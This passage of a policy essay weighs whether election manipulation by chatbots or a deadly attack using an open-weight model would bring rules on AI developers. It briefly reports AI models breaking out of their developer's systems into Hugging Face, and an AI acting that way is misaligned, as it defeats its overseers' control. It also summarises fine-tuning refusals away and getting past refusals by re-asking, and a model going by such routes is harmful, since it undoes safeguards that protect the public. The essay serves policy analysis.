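These shifts would be alarming if a campaign could reproduce them at scale, but volunteers in a paid study agree to talk to a chatbot and most voters wouldn't. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), reported two experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people exposed to them. Including the expense of reaching voters, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter,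 against $100 for ordinary campaigning. Ten thousand extra votes would then cost $480,000 to $740,000 instead of $1 million, so a campaign would save money but gain no new kind of power. Ordinary campaigning was also much easier to expand.

Chatbots that people already use already have an audience. Suppose two million Georgia voters asked a popular chatbot about an election, and a slight lean in its answers switched one in 100 of their votes (an invented rate) from one candidate to the other. That would move 20,000 votes and change the margin by 40,000. Biden won the state by about 12,000 votes in 2020.

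### Whether that would bring rules on models

The answer probably depends on who ran the chatbot. If a campaign built a persuasion bot on somebody else's model, the campaign would again be the known speaker, and lawmakers would probably require bots to identify themselves. California has required this since 2019 of bots that try to influence votes by passing as human. If a foreign government ran the chatbot, attention would go to that government and to the platform that carried it.

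A developer whose assistant had favoured a candidate would be in much the same position as xAI during the Grok scandal. It would have trained the model, run the service and produced the words, so it could not blame a campaign or user. Section 230 might not protect it, since that law covers content provided by others, though courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots. The developer would almost certainly be blamed if there were proof that its staff had deliberately introduced the bias.

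Attribution would be harder than it was for the robocall. Conversations are private, and a voter who changes her mind after one may never suspect manipulation. Outsiders could measure the assistant's political bias by asking it the same questions thousands of times, but they could not show how many votes it had changed. A leaked instruction or a whistleblower would persuade the public much more than a statistical estimate would.

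New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths, serious injuries or large property damage, so a stolen election would not qualify. The EU's code of practice, however, lists "harmful manipulation" among the dangers that its signatories must assess, so a stolen election in Europe could lead to tighter duties on developers under existing law. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its safety framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the issue through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave.

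In the United States, the demand would probably be for neutral answers. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" already requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, and no disaster prompted it. A law forcing every developer to make its chatbot neutral would face the same First Amendment objections as the deepfake laws, because the government would be deciding which political answers were acceptable. Requiring developers to test models for persuasive power, publish the results and report secret political instructions would be easier to defend, though companies might still call it compelled speech.

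Election manipulation therefore has a good chance of leading to rules on developers only if a developer's own assistant is proven to have steered voters. Even then, a rule that covered only the most capable models could miss much of the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion training could make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

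## A disaster traced to an open-weight model

Anyone who wanted to train a small model to persuade voters would probably start with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters ("weights") for anyone to download and run. In most of the disasters considered so far, the developer could at least close an account or take its model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A developer can't do either of these once it has published a model's weights.

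### What the developer gives up

Suppose a gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to shut down ambulance dispatch centres in three American states, and 40 people die. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw it.

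An open model's developer has no logs of the gang's conversations, but the gang might leave other traces, because the strongest open models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A model with two trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at four bits per parameter. The gang would probably rent servers, and the servers' owner would know who had paid. If the gang instead bought access from a company that runs open models for customers, that company might have logs of the conversations.

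The model could still be hard to identify, because anyone can retrain an open model and rename it. Anysphere, for example, built the Composer 2 model in its coding agent Cursor on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Finding out how much the model had helped would be easier than with a closed model. If police seized the gang's computer, independent researchers could run the same requests through an identical copy without the developer's cooperation.

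Blame would depend most on the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples of compliance. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused about 1% of harmful requests in two tests.

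The developer could therefore blame both the gang and whoever removed the safeguards. But every developer that publishes weights knows that people can remove the safeguards, and participants in the bank-hacking experiments heavily blamed a developer that had released its system despite a known danger. Some open models also have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

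Police could pursue the gang, the dispatch centres could repair their systems and legislators could regulate future models, but no government could switch off the model the gang used, and it would stay in circulation. If the AI Kill Switch Act covered open-weight models, it would require developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. They cannot do that, so they could comply only by not publishing the weights.

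### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open model. The research group Epoch AI tracks a similar gap on its own index of general ability. AISI tested only hacking, using short exercises and attacks on simulated company networks. Epoch AI also measured hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

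| What was compared | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka, 3 December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka, 3 December 2026) | Amazon Ergo, American | 177 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI, average since January 2026) | Best available at the time | 4 months |
| Hacking, short exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2, Chinese | 4 months |
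| Hacking, simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, Chinese | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | Best available at the time | 6–7 months |

Open models are therefore roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models, and governments usually take longer than that to pass a law. Congress took eight months to respond to Elixir Sulfanilamide and 21 to the second 737 MAX crash. Even if the gap were seven months and a law passed eight months after a disaster, anyone could by then download a model about as good as the best closed model at the time of the disaster. This assumes that the gap stays steady. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the sudden jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

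Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, but Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also publish open models. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

### Rules that might follow

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence for publishing weights above a capability level | Developers in that country | Foreign developers; weights already published |
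| Limits on Chinese models | Companies that use or supply them | Criminals; copies already downloaded; open models from elsewhere |
| Duties on hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | Private sharing; sites abroad |
| Tests for all frontier developers | Open and closed developers within the government's reach | Most developers abroad; changes made after release |

A licence for publishing weights would count as frontier-model regulation, because it would depend on what a model can do. The United States has so far not required one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

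Courts might also object. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the controls before the court could decide. No court has settled whether model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read as they can source code, also count as speech.

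The government could restrict Chinese models much faster, because the Commerce Department already has the power to ban technology from foreign adversaries. It used that power in June 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. People who already had the software could keep it, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model would keep working just as well without them, although better models would appear.

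US officials have already considered milder measures. AsiaOne reports that they discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign organisations. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so by October 2026. Neither measure would have hindered the ambulance gang, and the disclosure rule would not have applied to it because it had no website. Such limits would also not affect American frontier developers, since they depend on where a model comes from.

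A rule for hosting sites would be easier to enforce, because most people download open models from a few places. Such a rule could require sites to check models for dangerous abilities, remove models when ordered and record who downloads the strongest ones. But weights can also spread outside these sites. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Chinese developers can also use hosting sites in China.

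Tests before release would apply to developers of both open and closed models, but they matter more for open models because the developer cannot fix a problem afterwards. For the tests to be useful, testers have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version was weaker than o3, a closed model it had rated below its high-risk threshold.

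Regulators could also ask what data a model was trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still lacked the knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But it could use the information if someone included it in the request. Filtering would also be hard to apply to hacking, which takes much the same skill as ordinary programming.

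The testing framework that the White House showed AI companies in August currently covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but leaves out American open-weight ones, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. People familiar with the plan said that open models might have to take part later if their abilities jumped.

### What the EU and China already do

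The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, they have the same duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents as developers of closed models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw the model, which would remove the official download but not the copies people have already made.

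Responsibility for modified versions is a larger problem. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who changes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also identifies significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open models.

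China has come closer to licensing open release, at least on paper. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) explains that a large model would be restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

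The draft is much looser than those thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, including the published versions of both models. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), companies that want to publish a restricted technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically. The ministry would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps or online services. It said it wanted to stop malicious groups from getting tools such as AI that writes malicious code, and to keep AI under human control.

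Exporters must register until the final list takes effect. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft came out.

If an attack using a Chinese model killed people, Beijing might stop approving open releases automatically, either to calm a dispute with Washington or because the next attack could hit a Chinese city. It would then control the next Kimi model far more effectively than any American law could, but it could not recall the Kimi models that people already have.

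### The case for keeping models open

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, which had refused nothing in SaferAI's evaluation. Commercial models had refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that these models' safeguards struggle to distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers also let Hugging Face avoid sending sensitive data to another company during the emergency. The model's lack of refusals would make it equally useful to the ambulance gang.

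Delangue has a commercial interest here, since Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but his problem was real. A closed developer could offer vetted defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. But a company under attack cannot wait for approval, and it would still have to send its data to the developer.

The other main benefit of open-weight models is that users don't depend on the developer. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for 19 days in June because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. This could not have happened to anyone running a downloaded model. AISI also counts privacy and some kinds of safety research among the benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava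 disease on a phone with no signal.

Those two uses are a good reason not to ban all open models, but they hardly count against limiting the most capable ones, because neither the broadcaster nor the farmers need a model that can break into a company network. Hugging Face did need a strong model, so a capability limit would have hindered it.

### Which developers the rules would reach

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models than to encourage ones with advanced hacking abilities. He added that governments would then have to protect the people who had lost access to those models, perhaps by providing AI defences themselves. If he is right, a disaster traced to an open model would lead to rules on publishing weights, which would benefit developers of closed models.

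Closed developers would gain because open models compete with them on price. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking such an advantage when it published its report on Chinese hackers. That accusation would be less persuasive after a real disaster, because the closed developers could cite 40 deaths rather than their own warnings.

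Recent American policy gives reason to doubt Trager's prediction. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. After the Hugging Face attack, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that the country should support open models that can compete with China's, so that American companies need not depend on Chinese ones. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which all publish open models, would also lobby against a general limit on open models. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would more likely lead to limits on Chinese models. Officials could impose those limits without Congress, and few American companies would fight them hard.

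The other prediction is that such a disaster would expose every frontier developer to regulation. An ability that appears in an open model has usually existed in a closed one for some months, so legislators might decide that rules should apply as soon as a closed developer finds it. A duty to report dangerous abilities would give hospitals, utilities and dispatch centres four to seven months to prepare for the open version. Testing rules for American companies would do little about a Chinese model, but they might pass anyway if the bills were ready, as the requirement that drugs be proved effective passed after thalidomide.

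American developers could also come under scrutiny if the gang's model had been copied from one of theirs. Officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and AsiaOne reports that the FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. If the gang's model had learned to hack from Claude, senators would ask why Anthropic had not noticed. But Anthropic would have a good chance of being treated as the victim of a theft, and it introduced new protections against distillation in October.

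Developers of closed models already have an argument against regulation. Uren (2026) contends in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep advanced hacking abilities from attackers because open models are so close to the frontier. A company facing a new testing law could say that the law would burden it while attackers downloaded an open model from abroad. This argument is strongest against rules that limit who may use a closed model and weaker against testing, which can also uncover dangers unrelated to misuse, such as a model breaking out of its developer's systems.

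General rules on frontier developers therefore seem less likely after an attack with a Chinese open model than after another breakout like July's. The result could be different if the gang had used Ergo. There would be no foreign company to blame, the power to ban foreign technology would not apply, and the victims' families could sue Amazon in an American court. Congress would have to choose between restricting the release of weights and testing everyone's models. Amazon would have a strong reason to prefer testing, because that rule would also apply to its closed competitors.
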